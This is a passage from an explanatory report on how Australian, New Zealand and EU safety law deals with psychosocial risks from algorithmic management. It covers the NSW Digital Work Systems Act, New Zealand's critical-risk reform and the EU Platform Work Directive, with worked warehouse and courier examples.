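| Poor change management | Arrives without consultation, or clashes with older systems |
| Poor organisational justice | Watches people unfairly, or makes biased or faulty decisions about them |
| Poor recognition | Passes on customers' complaints about the platform as if they were about the worker, or reduces human feedback |
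| Remote or isolated work | Reduces everyday contact with colleagues |
| Harmful behaviour | Frustrates customers, who then abuse staff, or helps people to create harassing material |
| Traumatic material | Exposes people to distressing content without adequate filters |
| Fatigue | Allocates work without regard to breaks, or keeps people connected outside working hours |
| Physical hazards | Hurries people, increases repetitive or sedentary work, or moves a robot into someone |

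The entries are examples of what might go wrong, and the guidance does not estimate how often each occurs. The surveys of European workers support the rows on pace and control much better than those on recognition or role clarity. The fact sheet also lists benefits. For instance, automation can take over heavy lifting, and filters can keep distressing files away from staff.

Organisational justice, meaning fair decisions and procedures, is the least familiar of these as a safety matter. Because it is included, a biased rostering algorithm may be a safety issue as well as a discrimination issue. The fact sheet adds that workers may lack the authority to override the software's wrong decisions, and may be responsible, sometimes legally, for decisions they can neither control nor explain.

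Reviewing AI output is hard to classify as a hazard. Safe Work Australia treats it as a cause of under-stimulating work, but SafeWork SA, South Australia's regulator, lists high vigilance with little margin for error as an example of excessive demands. Someone who checks an AI agent's code all day could face both problems, since the work is dull but missing a mistake can have serious consequences. A firm that looked only for overwork might miss the under-stimulation.

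The strongest of the suggested controls is to design automated work so that people can change its pace, switch tasks or take a break. This addresses low job control directly and helps people manage heavy demands. Rostering software that warns of likely fatigue is weaker, because it helps only if a manager then changes the roster. Safe Work Australia also recommends human oversight and audits to check that the technology works as planned. As the fact sheet's point about overrides shows, oversight protects workers only if supervisors can reverse the bad decisions they see.

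Businesses should also review their controls before a change, such as a software update, that is likely to bring risks the controls may not handle. Examples include an update that shortens the time allowed for each item and, from the fact sheet, one that disables an alarm. An update that only corrects a spelling mistake would not require a review. Even a harmless update can add to workloads while people relearn the system. If a supplier controls the updates, the business may have no chance to review them first.

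This guidance is not binding. Safe Work Australia is not a regulator, and Victoria does not use the model laws. But a business's duty depends partly on what it ought to know about a risk, and OHS Reps' *New Safe Work Australia guidance*, from Victoria's union movement, argues that the guidance is part of that knowledge even in Victoria. This seems right, and it means that any Australian firm that has bought pace-setting software since July 2026 has a weak case for claiming it did not know the risks.

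### The European Union and ISO 45003

The EU has no directive devoted to psychosocial risk, but the Framework Directive's general duty is broad enough to cover it, and some of the directive's principles of prevention concern job design. Article 6 requires employers to adapt work to the individual, with a view to alleviating "monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate". The drafters presumably had assembly lines in mind, but the phrase also fits work paced by a warehouse scanner. The article also requires a prevention policy that covers technology, the organisation of work and social relationships.

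The 1990 individual directive on display screen equipment goes further for office work. It requires employers to assess problems of mental stress at computer workstations and bars them from using software to check the quantity or quality of someone's work without that person's knowledge. It does not bar monitoring that workers know about, even if they cannot avoid it.

EU law differs from Australian law mainly in being less detailed. An Australian inspector has a definition of psychosocial hazard and a list of matters that the business should have considered. The EU leaves most of this to national law, so a Polish warehouse worker may have different legal protection from a Swedish one whose employer uses the same software. No study has yet compared the two approaches, so it is not known whether Australian workers are healthier as a result.

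ISO 45003, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2021, gives guidelines for managing psychosocial risk within a safety management system of the kind described in its companion standard, ISO 45001. It groups hazards under the organisation of work, social factors, and the work environment and equipment. The first group includes workload, pace and job control. The standard is voluntary. A multinational can use it as a common method for its assessments across countries, but following it does not prove that the firm has met its legal duty in any of them.

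### When monitoring is excessive

Australian regulations limit a worker's average noise exposure to 85 decibels over an eight-hour day. An inspector can measure this with a meter, and an employer can know in advance whether a workshop passes. No similar limit exists for monitoring, and a numerical one is unlikely to work.

The same data can protect or harm a worker, depending on who uses it. A van's tracker might be used to send help after a crash or to dock a driver's pay for a long lunch, and the number of location readings per hour would be the same. Safe Work Australia's fact sheet warns several times of "scope creep", in which a firm introduces a device for a legitimate purpose and later uses it to watch or punish people. A limit on the amount of data collected would not catch this change.

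Questionnaires come closer to measuring exposure. The 11-item scale that Nilsson and colleagues used on Swedish drivers and warehouse workers could show that one depot relies on algorithmic management more than another. However, a score that separates high from low exposure in a sample does not show at what level exposure becomes unsafe.

Judging monitoring by its purpose and consequences is probably more useful. An inspector could ask whether the business could achieve the same purpose with less data, and whether workers can slow down or take a toilet break without a penalty. They could also compare missed breaks, sick leave and reported pain before and after the firm tightened a target. These assessments require judgement, but so does much of the general duty, and regulators have begun to exercise it. The federal regulator, Comcare, recognises intrusive surveillance as a hazard, according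 to OHS Reps' *Digital Work Systems Tool*. In New South Wales, the regulator has issued a prohibition notice over psychosocial risk, which Allens' *Recent developments in work health and safety law* (2025) interprets as a sign of growing attention to white-collar workplaces.

This approach leaves the people who have to comply uncertain about what the law requires. NZ Herald described a study of 24 company officers in New Zealand, most of whom were unsure what "mental health" meant in safety law. One complained that there was "no playbook". Some of the confusion came from a belief that the risk often lay in workers' own personalities, an assumption the concept of a psychosocial hazard is meant to correct. Even so, breaking the duty is a crime, and directors have a fair complaint if nobody can tell them roughly what counts as a breach.

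### Whether the hierarchy of controls suits job design

Australian governments have disagreed about whether the hierarchy of controls should apply to psychosocial risks. The federal regulations apply the ordinary risk-management rules in full, including the hierarchy. The NSW Government's *Work Health and Safety Amendment Regulation 2022* (2022) left out the clause containing the hierarchy. Victoria wrote its own version because WorkSafe Victoria considers the traditional hierarchy less suited to these hazards.

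The middle levels of the list are hard to apply to psychosocial hazards. An employer cannot put a guard between a worker and their workload, as it could between a hand and a roller. Substitution is unclear too, since swapping one target for another may not reduce the strain. Victoria's version therefore removes these levels. An employer must first eliminate the risk if that is reasonably practicable. If not, the employer must reduce it by altering the management of work, the plant, the systems of work, the work design or the workplace environment, or by using information, instruction or training. The employer may rely on training alone only if none of the other controls is reasonably practicable, and training must not be the main control in a combination.

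In the warehouse, eliminating the hazard could mean abolishing individual time limits. If the firm can show that this is not reasonably practicable, it might lengthen the limits, let people choose the order of their tasks, or stop the system from issuing automatic warnings. A course on coping with pressure would come last. The traditional hierarchy would lead to much the same conclusion, because it also ranks changing the work above changing the worker. Victoria's version mainly prevents the firm from choosing the cheapest response, which is to send everyone on a resilience course and leave the quota unchanged.

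But neither version resolves the hardest problem with job design, which is that a change can move the strain elsewhere. If the warehouse relaxes its quota but promises customers the same delivery times, people may work longer shifts or skip their breaks. A guard on a conveyor rarely has such side effects. Firms therefore need to ask workers what happened after a change rather than assume that a sensible control worked.

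### New Zealand's critical risks

New Zealand is moving in the opposite direction. Its 2015 Act resembles Australia's model law. In *Managing psychosocial risks at work* (2025), WorkSafe New Zealand told all businesses that they must manage psychosocial risks. Parliament has since narrowed that duty for small firms through an amending Act, which received royal assent on 9 July 2026. Most of the Act comes into force on 1 April 2027.

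The reform separates "critical" risks from the rest. Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law* explains that a risk is critical if, when it occurs, it is likely to result in death, a notifiable injury, illness or incident, or a listed occupational disease. Some hazards, such as asbestos, qualify automatically. Firms with fewer than 20 workers will have to meet the core safety duties only for critical risks, although they must still provide basics such as first aid and drinking water. Larger firms must continue to manage every risk but put the critical ones first. Failing to prioritise is not an offence in itself for either group.

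Harm to mental health can be part of a critical risk only if it is likely to result in serious physical harm. Site Safe's *Summary of the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill Select Committee* gives the parliamentary committee's example of a traumatic experience at work that slows someone's reactions and makes a vehicle crash more likely.

Small firms will therefore lose most of their duty to manage psychosocial risks. If a courier company's app set its 12 drivers such tight deadlines that they drove exhausted, the company would probably still have to act, because a crash could easily kill someone. An office of 12 people whose software logs every pause and publishes a daily ranking would probably not have to act, even if the ranking made several of them anxious or burnt out. In its submission to the committee, *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* (2026), the Mental Health Foundation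 similarly warned that bullying, burnout and overwork may fall below the threshold.

It is not entirely clear which psychosocial harms count as critical risks. WorkSafe New Zealand describes critical risks as including those likely to cause "long-term harm", which seems broad enough to cover burnout, but the Act's definition contains no such general category. A small firm might still owe a duty where suicide was a likely result, though that likelihood would be very hard to establish in advance.

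The test suits physical accidents better than the harms that surveys associate with algorithmic management. It depends on how serious the outcome would be, not how likely it is, so a rare explosion counts while a common, moderate harm such as chronic stress does not. The New Zealand Government argues in the explanatory note to its *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* that broad duties had caused confusion and overcompliance. This argument has some merit for a builder with five staff, who may well do more good by checking the scaffolding than by writing a workload policy. The union federation NZCTU (2026) objects that the law gives less priority to stress, fatigue and violence, which workers face every day.

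The immediate effect on AI is likely to be modest. Big warehouses keep their full duties, and so do big platforms, because New Zealand's definition of a worker includes contractors. The gap in duties will be among small firms that buy the same monitoring software off the shelf.

The reform may not survive in its present form. Labour has promised to repeal it, and New Zealand First, a member of the coalition that passed it, wants to revisit parts of it. The November 2026 election left that coalition without a majority and needing support from the centrist Opportunity Party, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government was unlikely to form before the new year. That would leave the government about three months to change the law before it takes effect.

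## The New South Wales duty on digital work systems

While New Zealand has narrowed its safety duty, New South Wales has explicitly included digital systems in its own. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026* requires businesses to protect workers from risks created by the algorithms, AI and other digital systems they use. It lists four risks that a business must consider when such a system allocates work. It also lets union officials require the business to help them inspect the system. Most of the Act does not yet appear to be in force. The duty will probably change little, because the general duty already covered most of these risks. The union power adds more to existing law and has caused most of the argument over the Act.

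### How the duty became law

Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty* traces the reform to a state parliamentary committee's report in 2022. The government first put the duty into a bill on 6 August 2025. That bill mainly concerned workers' compensation, and Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated* counts it as the third round of changes to the state's safety Act in 2025. The bill defined digital work systems as algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and software.

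The government later moved the duty into a separate bill, which Sophie Cotsis, the Minister for Work Health and Safety, introduced on 19 November 2025. According to McCabes' *NSW Regulates WHS Risks arising from Digital Work Systems* (2026), Cotsis argued that safety law had to deal with work intensification, unfair or unsafe allocation of work, and the psychosocial risks of automated decisions.

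The word "software" does not appear in the definition in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025), so the government had removed it before Parliament debated the separate bill. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, a law firm's guide, explains that the original wording might have covered email and messaging systems.

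The lower house passed the bill on 5 February 2026, according to NSW Parliament's record. The upper house passed it with amendments a week later, and the lower house accepted them the same day. The bill received assent on 18 February.

NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the version that left the lower house, already had both duties and the union power. The upper house's late amendments added a special notice period for union inspections of digital systems, a requirement for public consultation on the regulator's guidelines, and a general review of how the law was working. They also delayed the start of most of the Act until after the regulator has published its guidelines.

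### What counts as a digital work system

Section 4 defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". It does not define those four terms, so they take their ordinary meanings. On those meanings, removing "software" from the definition made little difference, because almost any program runs an algorithm. An email system that sorts messages by importance could still qualify, as could a spreadsheet that ranks staff by sales or a conveyor that starts when a parcel arrives. Mallesons also considers the definition's reach unsettled.

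This broad definition does little harm when applied to the duties, because a spreadsheet that affects nobody's health creates no liability even if it meets the definition. It also helps the law keep up with technology. An AI agent that assigns repair jobs to technicians is clearly covered, even if the drafters were mainly thinking of rostering software. The breadth matters more for the union power, because an official can ask to see anything within the definition that is relevant to a suspected breach.

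### The addition to the general duty

Section 19 sets out the state's general duty and then lists particular things that a business must ensure so far as is reasonably practicable, such as safe machinery and safe systems of work. The amendment adds to this list, in section 19(3)(c1), that the business's use of digital work systems must not put workers' health and safety at risk. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state's regulator, describes this as clarifying what the duty already includes.

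The new item applies to every use of such a system, whether or not it allocates work. It would cover both a program that logs an office worker's keystrokes and an agent that restarts a conveyor while a technician's hand is inside. It protects only workers, but the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011 No 10* (2011) counts volunteers and students on work experience as workers. A visitor hurt by the same conveyor would have to rely on an older part of section 19 that protects other people.

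The Act also binds the state government. Holding Redlich's *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026) advises public bodies on the new duty, which could apply to a hospital's rostering system as well as a warehouse's.

### The duty on allocating work

Section 21A is narrower. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation of work by a digital work system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. It must also consider whether allocating work by or using such a system creates or results in any of these risks:

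- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discriminatory practices or decisions

Because the duty covers work allocated "by or using" a digital work system, a firm must still consider these risks when a supervisor approves each roster the software proposes. The supervisor is still using the software to allocate work.

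The Act does not specify when a workload or metric becomes excessive or unreasonable. Mallesons suggests that existing codes of practice on psychosocial hazards and fatigue may help. A metric can also be unreasonable without being excessive. For example, a target of 50 items an hour might be easy to meet, but the system would still be unreasonable if it counted a fire evacuation as idle time.

Parliament narrowed the fourth risk to unlawful discriminatory practices. Mallesons' *AI related changes coming to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* describes an earlier version that covered discriminatory practices in general. Software that gives the best shifts to people who live nearby may be unfair, but it would fall under this risk only if it broke discrimination law. Safe Work Australia's guidance is broader, because it lists biased or faulty decisions as a possible hazard without requiring that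 they be unlawful.

The most important problem missing from the list is low job control, which has the strongest evidence behind it. The list also omits unpredictable hours and isolation. The general duty and the psychosocial regulations still cover all three, but a firm that treated section 21A as a complete checklist could overlook them.

A breach of section 21A can be prosecuted in the same way as a breach of the general duty. L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, puts the maximum penalty for the most serious category of offence at $2,318,844.55, ten years in prison, or both. This is presumably the limit for an individual who runs a business, since companies cannot go to prison and the model laws set higher fines for them.

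### An example: the warehouse pick rate

The law firm Carroll & O'Dea gives warehouses that use algorithms to drive productivity targets as an example of the technology behind the reform. Suppose the parcel warehouse's scanner system, which logs every pause, sets a target of 300 items an hour and flags the slowest tenth of workers after each shift. Anyone flagged three times in a month gets a warning.

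The old duty already applied to the pick rate, the flags and the warnings, because they are part of the warehouse's system of work. Section 17 therefore required the firm to eliminate or minimise the risks so far as was reasonably practicable.

Section 18 sets out how to decide what is reasonably practicable. The firm must weigh all relevant matters, including five that the Act names:

1. **Likelihood.** How likely is the pace to hurt someone? First-aid records, sick leave and missed breaks would all help to answer this.
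2. **Severity.** A sore wrist that recovers overnight matters less than a permanent shoulder injury, or a hand caught in a conveyor because someone was rushing.
3. **Knowledge.** The test covers what the firm ought reasonably to know as well as what it does know. A manager who never asks pickers about pain cannot rely on having heard no complaints.
4. **Available controls.** The firm could lower the rate, allow more time for heavy items, let people vary their pace during the shift, or stop issuing automatic warnings.
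5. **Cost.** This comes last, after the firm has assessed the risk and the ways to reduce it. The firm must consider whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose the warehouse must pick 24,000 items in an eight-hour shift. At 300 items an hour each, it needs 10 pickers. At 270, it needs just over 11, so the slower rate costs roughly one extra wage per shift. If several pickers have developed shoulder injuries and the slower rate would prevent most of them, that cost is unlikely to be grossly disproportionate. The firm has a much better case for keeping its rate if the only evidence is that people dislike the scanner.

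An inspector could have made this argument before 2026. Offences under the Act also generally carry strict liability, so a prosecutor would not usually have to prove that anyone meant to overwork the pickers.

Section 21A adds a set of questions that the firm has to ask about its software:

| Risk to consider | What it could mean in the warehouse |
| --- | --- |
| Workloads | Can people pick 300 items an hour for a whole shift without pain or missed breaks? |
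| Metrics | Does the rate allow for heavy items, conveyor jams and badly stocked aisles? |
| Monitoring | Does the firm need a record of every pause, or would hourly totals do? |
| Discrimination | Does the system unlawfully penalise pregnant or disabled workers, for example by flagging them for being slower? |

Under the old law, the firm could write a long risk assessment about forklifts and lifting without mentioning the pick rate. An inspector would then have to show that the rate was a hazard and that the firm should have recognised it. Under section 21A, failing to consider the pick rate may itself be a breach. The requirement to consider the four risks also lacks the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a firm probably could not use cost as an excuse for not considering them.

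As under the psychosocial regulations, a firm can consider every listed risk and still keep its pick rate if it could not reasonably do more. Section 21A does not set a maximum rate, give pickers a right to know how the system calculates their targets, or require a person to review each warning. In the warehouse, its main effect would be to add the pick rate to the risk assessment.

*New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article in the state Law Society's journal, LSJ, predicts that compliance will depend partly on whether a business can explain how its system allocates work in practice. The warehouse could find this difficult if the rate comes from a supplier's model. Even so, the manager should be able to say what data the system uses, who can change the rate, and what happens to people who miss it.

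### The union power to inspect

A WHS entry permit holder is a union official with a permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission to enter workplaces. Permit holders can already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach of the safety Act. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* confirms that this includes digital systems. But an official who can inspect a scanner may be unable to log in to the program that sets the pick rate, or to understand its settings.

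The Act amends section 118 so that a permit holder can require a business to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system. The permit holder must suspect a breach to which the system is relevant, and must give the business at least 48 hours' notice but no more than 14 days'. The business does not have to help if doing so would break a state or federal law.

In the warehouse, pickers might tell their union that they skip toilet breaks to keep up. That could be enough for a union official to suspect a breach, even without knowing anything about the software. After giving notice, the official might ask the manager to open the program, show how it calculates the rate and explain whether it counts breaks as idle time. The official might also ask whether the rate rose before the complaints began. Whether a request is reasonable will depend heavily on the regulator's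 guidelines. Asking to see a settings page seems modest, but asking for a year of every picker's movements would be much harder to justify.

The notice period reduces the risk of disruption, but it also gives a dishonest firm time to hide a problem. A firm can lower a pick rate with a few clicks, which is much easier than rebuilding an unsafe loading dock in two days. Logs of past settings may therefore be more useful to an official than the settings on the day of the visit.

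The maximum fine for refusing to help is 121 penalty units for an individual and 607 for a company, according to *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations* (Rose, 2026). Penalty units let the law set fines without fixing a dollar amount, and law firms have converted these ones differently. Mallesons gives figures of $13,310 and $66,770, which works out to $110 per unit. A large company might rather risk a fine of around that size than reveal how a valuable system works.

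Business groups object that union officials could access internal emails, payroll and personnel files, including workers' personal information. The broad definition partly justifies this concern. The relevance requirement should keep most emails and payroll records out of an inspection about pick rates, but the pick-rate logs are personal data too. The guidelines could reduce this problem by telling firms to replace names with numbers unless an individual's case is at issue.

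A related worry is that unions could use a safety inspection to gain an advantage in bargaining. Pick rates affect staffing and pay as well as health, so data on them would be useful for both bargaining and safety. If the parties disagree about an official's right of entry, any of them can call in a SafeWork NSW inspector, and the Industrial Relations Commission can deal with the dispute as it sees fit. These safeguards seem reasonable, though nobody can know how well they work until unions use the power.

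The case for the access power is that workers often cannot see how a system makes decisions about them. A picker may notice that the rate has risen from 280 to 300 but not know whether the cause was the season, a manager's decision or the picker's own speed last month. Unions NSW, the state's peak union body, called the reform a "landmark victory for workers". The access power justifies that enthusiasm better than the duty does, because it could give workers' representatives information they currently struggle to get.

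### When the Act takes effect

Only the provisions that allow SafeWork NSW to develop and issue guidelines took effect when the Act received assent. The new duties and the union power will take effect on a date the government proclaims, which must be at least a month after SafeWork NSW publishes the guidelines. SafeWork NSW was still developing them in June 2026, and neither final guidelines nor a start date appears to have been published since.

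The regulator planned two rounds of discussion with selected groups, then a public consultation of four to six weeks on draft guidelines. It can issue interim guidelines, or guidelines for particular classes of people, work or workplaces, so it could begin with large warehouses and leave small offices until later. Mallesons reads the Act as barring permit holders from entering a workplace to inspect its digital systems until guidelines cover that workplace. SafeWork NSW's account implies a narrower restriction, in which permit holders keep their existing right to inspect and only the right to assistance depends on guidelines.

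It is odd that the duties depend on these guidelines, which concern union inspections. A warehouse can consider whether its pick rate is excessive without them. Tying the duties to the guidelines means that a disagreement about union access can delay the less controversial parts of the Act.

Because of the delay, the duties might operate only briefly or never start. Under SafeWork NSW's plan, the new provisions cannot start until about two months after draft guidelines appear, even if the regulator finalises the guidelines as soon as consultation ends. The next state election is due in March 2027, and the opposition Coalition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they form a government.

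The Act also requires two ministerial reviews. Under section 276D, the minister must review the provisions if the model WHS laws come to cover substantially the same subject. The minister would have to decide, among other things, whether the model laws protect workers better. This makes it easier for New South Wales to return to the national template later.

Section 276E requires a more general review of whether the provisions still suit their aims and whether they have caused any adverse outcomes. The two available accounts differ on its timing. SafeWork NSW says the review follows 12 months after the review provision starts, with a report to Parliament within 18 months. Mallesons says it must take place within 12 months of the changes starting. The regulator's version is more detailed and makes more sense, since there would be almost no inspections or prosecutions to examine in the first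 few months.

### Whether the state needed a new duty

Both sides largely agree that the general duty already covered digital systems. Daniel Mookhey, the state's treasurer, told the upper house that the bill would "put beyond doubt" that safety law applies to them. Cotsis said it clarifies that managers are responsible when they delegate tasks to an algorithm that causes harm. Mallesons reports that many commentators consider a specific duty unnecessary because the general one already applies. SafeWork NSW calls this part of the Act a clarification, but Greenwood (2026), in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, told members of the lobby group Business NSW that the Act expands the primary duty.

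The critics are mostly right about the law, because nearly every improvement that section 21A might produce in the warehouse was already available under sections 17 to 19. But a legal duty can exist for years without managers applying it to their software. A director may take "safe systems of work" to mean lifting procedures, but will probably ask about the rostering program after reading about algorithms and excessive metrics. LSJ expects SafeWork NSW to move towards proactive audits of systems, which could matter more than the new wording.

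Another objection, much like the Robens committee's complaint about factory rules, is that detailed provisions make a general duty less adaptable. This applies less to section 21A than it would to a fixed limit on pick rates. The section sets out what firms must consider but lets them choose the controls, and excessive workloads will remain a problem whatever technology replaces today's scanners. The new item in section 19 also cannot reduce the general duty, because it belongs to a list that begins "Without limiting".

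Mallesons also reports that some stakeholders criticise the law for treating digital systems separately. This objection is stronger, because section 21A probably does not apply if a supervisor enforces the same pick rate with a stopwatch. A firm could wrongly conclude that it should examine its software rather than its targets. The separate duty is easier to justify for monitoring, which no supervisor could do as thoroughly as software.

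The Act also adds to the differences between states. A company with warehouses in Sydney and Brisbane would have to consider section 21A's four risks only in Sydney, although its general duty is much the same in both cities. The extra work should be small for a company that already assesses psychosocial hazards properly. The union power could cause more difficulty, because a company might have to reveal a system in New South Wales that it can keep closed in another state.

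### The national review

Safe Work Australia has since finished its Best Practice Review, a national review of the model laws. It published a discussion paper on 1 September 2025 and received 118 written responses. According to its summary, respondents strongly supported consistent national laws but were increasingly worried about differences between jurisdictions. They also wanted more attention to emerging risks, including digital work and AI.

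The review's final report appeared in October 2026. *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement by Australia's peak union body, the ACTU, says the report calls for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies. The strategy would address workplace surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and reduced worker control. According to the ACTU, the review also recommends stronger rights to consultation and representation, and better enforcement.

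The strategy includes reduced worker control, which is the main omission from section 21A's list. But a strategy creates no duties for businesses, and it would not trigger the review in section 276D, which depends on the model laws themselves covering the same subject.

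## The European Union's platform-work rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, created a new duty for online platforms to assess how their automated systems affect workers' health. It also bans platforms from using those systems to put "undue pressure" on workers, which goes further than anything in the New South Wales Act. But these protections cover only people in an employment relationship, whereas New South Wales added software to a safety duty that already protected contractors. Under the directive, a genuinely self-employed courier gets rights over data and decisions but no safety protection. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing the directive into national law.

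### Three kinds of law in one directive

The directive combines employment, data protection and safety law because a platform's software raises issues in all three. When an app offers a delivery, it may use couriers' locations and ratings to decide whom to ask, and it may set a deadline that makes the courier hurry. By doing both, the platform exercises the sort of control that normally makes a company an employer.

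This combination largely explains who gets which rights under the directive. Its rules on data and automated decisions mostly apply whatever contract a person has, because EU data protection law protects every individual. Its safety rules leave out the self-employed because they follow EU safety law, which protects workers.

A digital labour platform is a business whose service meets four conditions:

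- It operates at least partly at a distance by electronic means, such as an app or a website.
- A customer requests it.
- Organising paid work by individuals is a necessary and essential part of it.
- It uses automated systems to monitor people or to make decisions about them.

Apps for ride-hailing, food delivery and cleaning can qualify, as can websites that hand out small online tasks. A site that only lists local plumbers does not qualify, because it plays no further part in organising their work. Services that mainly rent out property, or that help people resell their own goods, also fall outside the definition. A platform's headquarters can be anywhere, as long as people do the work in the EU.

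The directive does not cover most workplaces, although EU-OSHA's *Directive 2024/2831/EU* (2024) describes it as introducing rules on algorithmic management "in the workplace". The parcel warehouse is probably outside its scope because it assigns tasks to staff on shifts and does not match customers' requests with individuals who are free to take them. Its scanners would not bring it under the directive even if they tracked people more closely than any delivery app does.

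An automated monitoring system electronically monitors, supervises or evaluates people's work, or helps someone do so. An automated decision-making system makes or supports decisions that significantly affect people, such as who gets an order, how much it pays or whether someone loses their account.

The word "support" matters in both definitions. EU data protection law already had special safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing, but a company could try to avoid them by having a manager approve each decision. The directive's definition includes software that only makes recommendations, so an AI agent that reads customers' complaints and suggests which couriers to suspend would qualify even if a person made every final decision.

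### The safety duty in Article 12

Article 12 applies the risk-management cycle of ordinary safety law to software. A platform must:

1. evaluate the risks of its automated systems to workers' safety and health, particularly the risk of accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic risks
2. assess whether the systems' safeguards suit those risks, given the conditions in which people work
3. introduce appropriate preventive and protective measures.

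The Framework Directive already required employers to do most of this, and it still applies. Article 12 makes clear that an app's deadlines and rankings belong in the risk assessment, much as section 21A does for pick rates in New South Wales.

Suppose a food delivery app gives couriers 25 minutes for each order. It ranks them by punctuality and by how many orders they accept, and offers the highest-ranked couriers the best shifts. One accident risk is that 25 minutes may be enough on a dry afternoon but not on an icy night. The main ergonomic risk might be hours of cycling with a heavy bag.

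The psychosocial risk comes largely from the ranking, because a courier who fears losing shifts may skip breaks or accept a job that feels dangerous. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Interviews like these cannot show how often this happens, but a platform could look for the hazard in its own records.

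Next, the platform has to check its safeguards. A button that pauses the delivery clock in bad weather is a poor safeguard if pressing it lowers the courier's ranking. Lengthening deadlines automatically when roads are icy would be better, as would no longer counting refusals against couriers, and both would be much stronger safeguards than a video about winter cycling.

The directive's preamble explains the harm in terms close to Karasek's demand-control model. Algorithmic management raises the pace of work and reduces the gaps between tasks, while opaque systems leave workers with little influence over what they do. The preamble therefore recognises low job control, the main omission from the list in section 21A. It also calls on platforms to share their risk evaluations with workers, their representatives and the authorities. Article 12 does not repeat this explicitly, but it applies the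 Framework Directive's information rules, which give safety representatives access to risk assessments. An individual courier's access is less certain.

Platforms must consult workers or their representatives about these risks. Under Article 13, they must also consult representatives before making decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change how they use one. The representatives can choose an expert to assist them if they need one to understand the system. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. These rights apply earlier than the union power in New South Wales, which an official can use only after suspecting a breach.

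Article 12 extends the duty to any automated system that affects platform workers "in any manner", even if its effects are not significant enough to meet the definition of a decision-making system. Platforms must also take measures against violence and harassment, including giving workers a way to report them. Couriers need a reporting channel because they have no workplace to return to and often no supervisor to tell when a customer is aggressive.

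### What counts as undue pressure

Article 12(3) of the directive bans platforms from using automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their safety or their physical and mental health. Unlike the British and Australian duties, the ban has no "reasonably practicable" limit. As the ban is worded, a platform that endangered its couriers could not defend itself by showing that safer delivery deadlines would cost too much.

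However, the word "undue" may restore some of that balancing, and the directive does not define it. Every deadline creates some pressure, so a court will have to decide how much is too much. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters saw undue pressure as one way of endangering health. If so, an inspector would need evidence of a risk to health, not only of strict management. The rest of the ban also needs some limit, because any app that sends cyclists into traffic puts their safety at risk.

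An app that suspends couriers for missing a deadline they can meet only by running red lights would probably break the ban, while one that only shows an estimated arrival time probably would not. Bonuses are harder to classify. A courier offered an extra €15 for completing 12 deliveries in three hours faces no punishment or threat, but has a strong reason to ride too fast after the eleventh. Because the directive focuses on how a platform uses its systems, an inspector should be able to consider bonuses as well as penalties.

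### Data limits, transparency and human decisions

Articles 7 to 11 regulate what data platforms' software may process and what decisions it may make. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or on their private conversations. They may not collect data while someone is neither working nor offering to work, predict whether people will join a union or go on strike, or infer characteristics such as ethnicity, disability and state of health. They may check a courier's face against that courier's stored photograph, but not against a database of other people.

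Workers cannot waive these protections. According to the preamble, people who depend on a platform for work often cannot freely choose whether to consent, so platforms should not rely on their consent to process personal data.

The bans also restrict how a platform can carry out its safety duty. Article 12 requires it to assess psychosocial risks, but Article 7 prevents its app from detecting distress in a courier's voice or messages. A system that judged tiredness from someone's face might also be unlawful if it inferred their health. The platform still has good options, such as limiting daily working hours, examining late orders and crashes, or asking a union to run an anonymous survey. But its app cannot check whether a courier who has logged off is resting or working for a competitor, so limits on hours will miss some exhausted couriers.

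Article 8 covers data protection impact assessments, which examine the risks of processing personal data. Platforms must seek the views of the people who work through them and give the finished assessment to workers' representatives.

Article 9's transparency rules require a platform to explain in writing, by the first working day, what it monitors and what kinds of decision its software makes or supports. It must also disclose the main factors in those decisions and their relative importance. The delivery app would have to tell couriers that refusals lower their ranking and roughly how much refusals count compared with lateness. The platform must update people before any change that affects working conditions. Couriers can also take their ratings to another platform, which might make it easier to leave one that treats them badly.

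Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. They must have enough trained staff to do this, and those staff must have the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. That requirement will achieve little if one employee has to approve hundreds of suspensions an hour, so the staffing requirement may matter as much.

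Article 11 gives people the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to a contact person to discuss it with. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Anyone who disagrees can ask for a review and must receive a reasoned reply within two weeks. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, but they suggest that wrongful deactivations are common enough to need a quick remedy.

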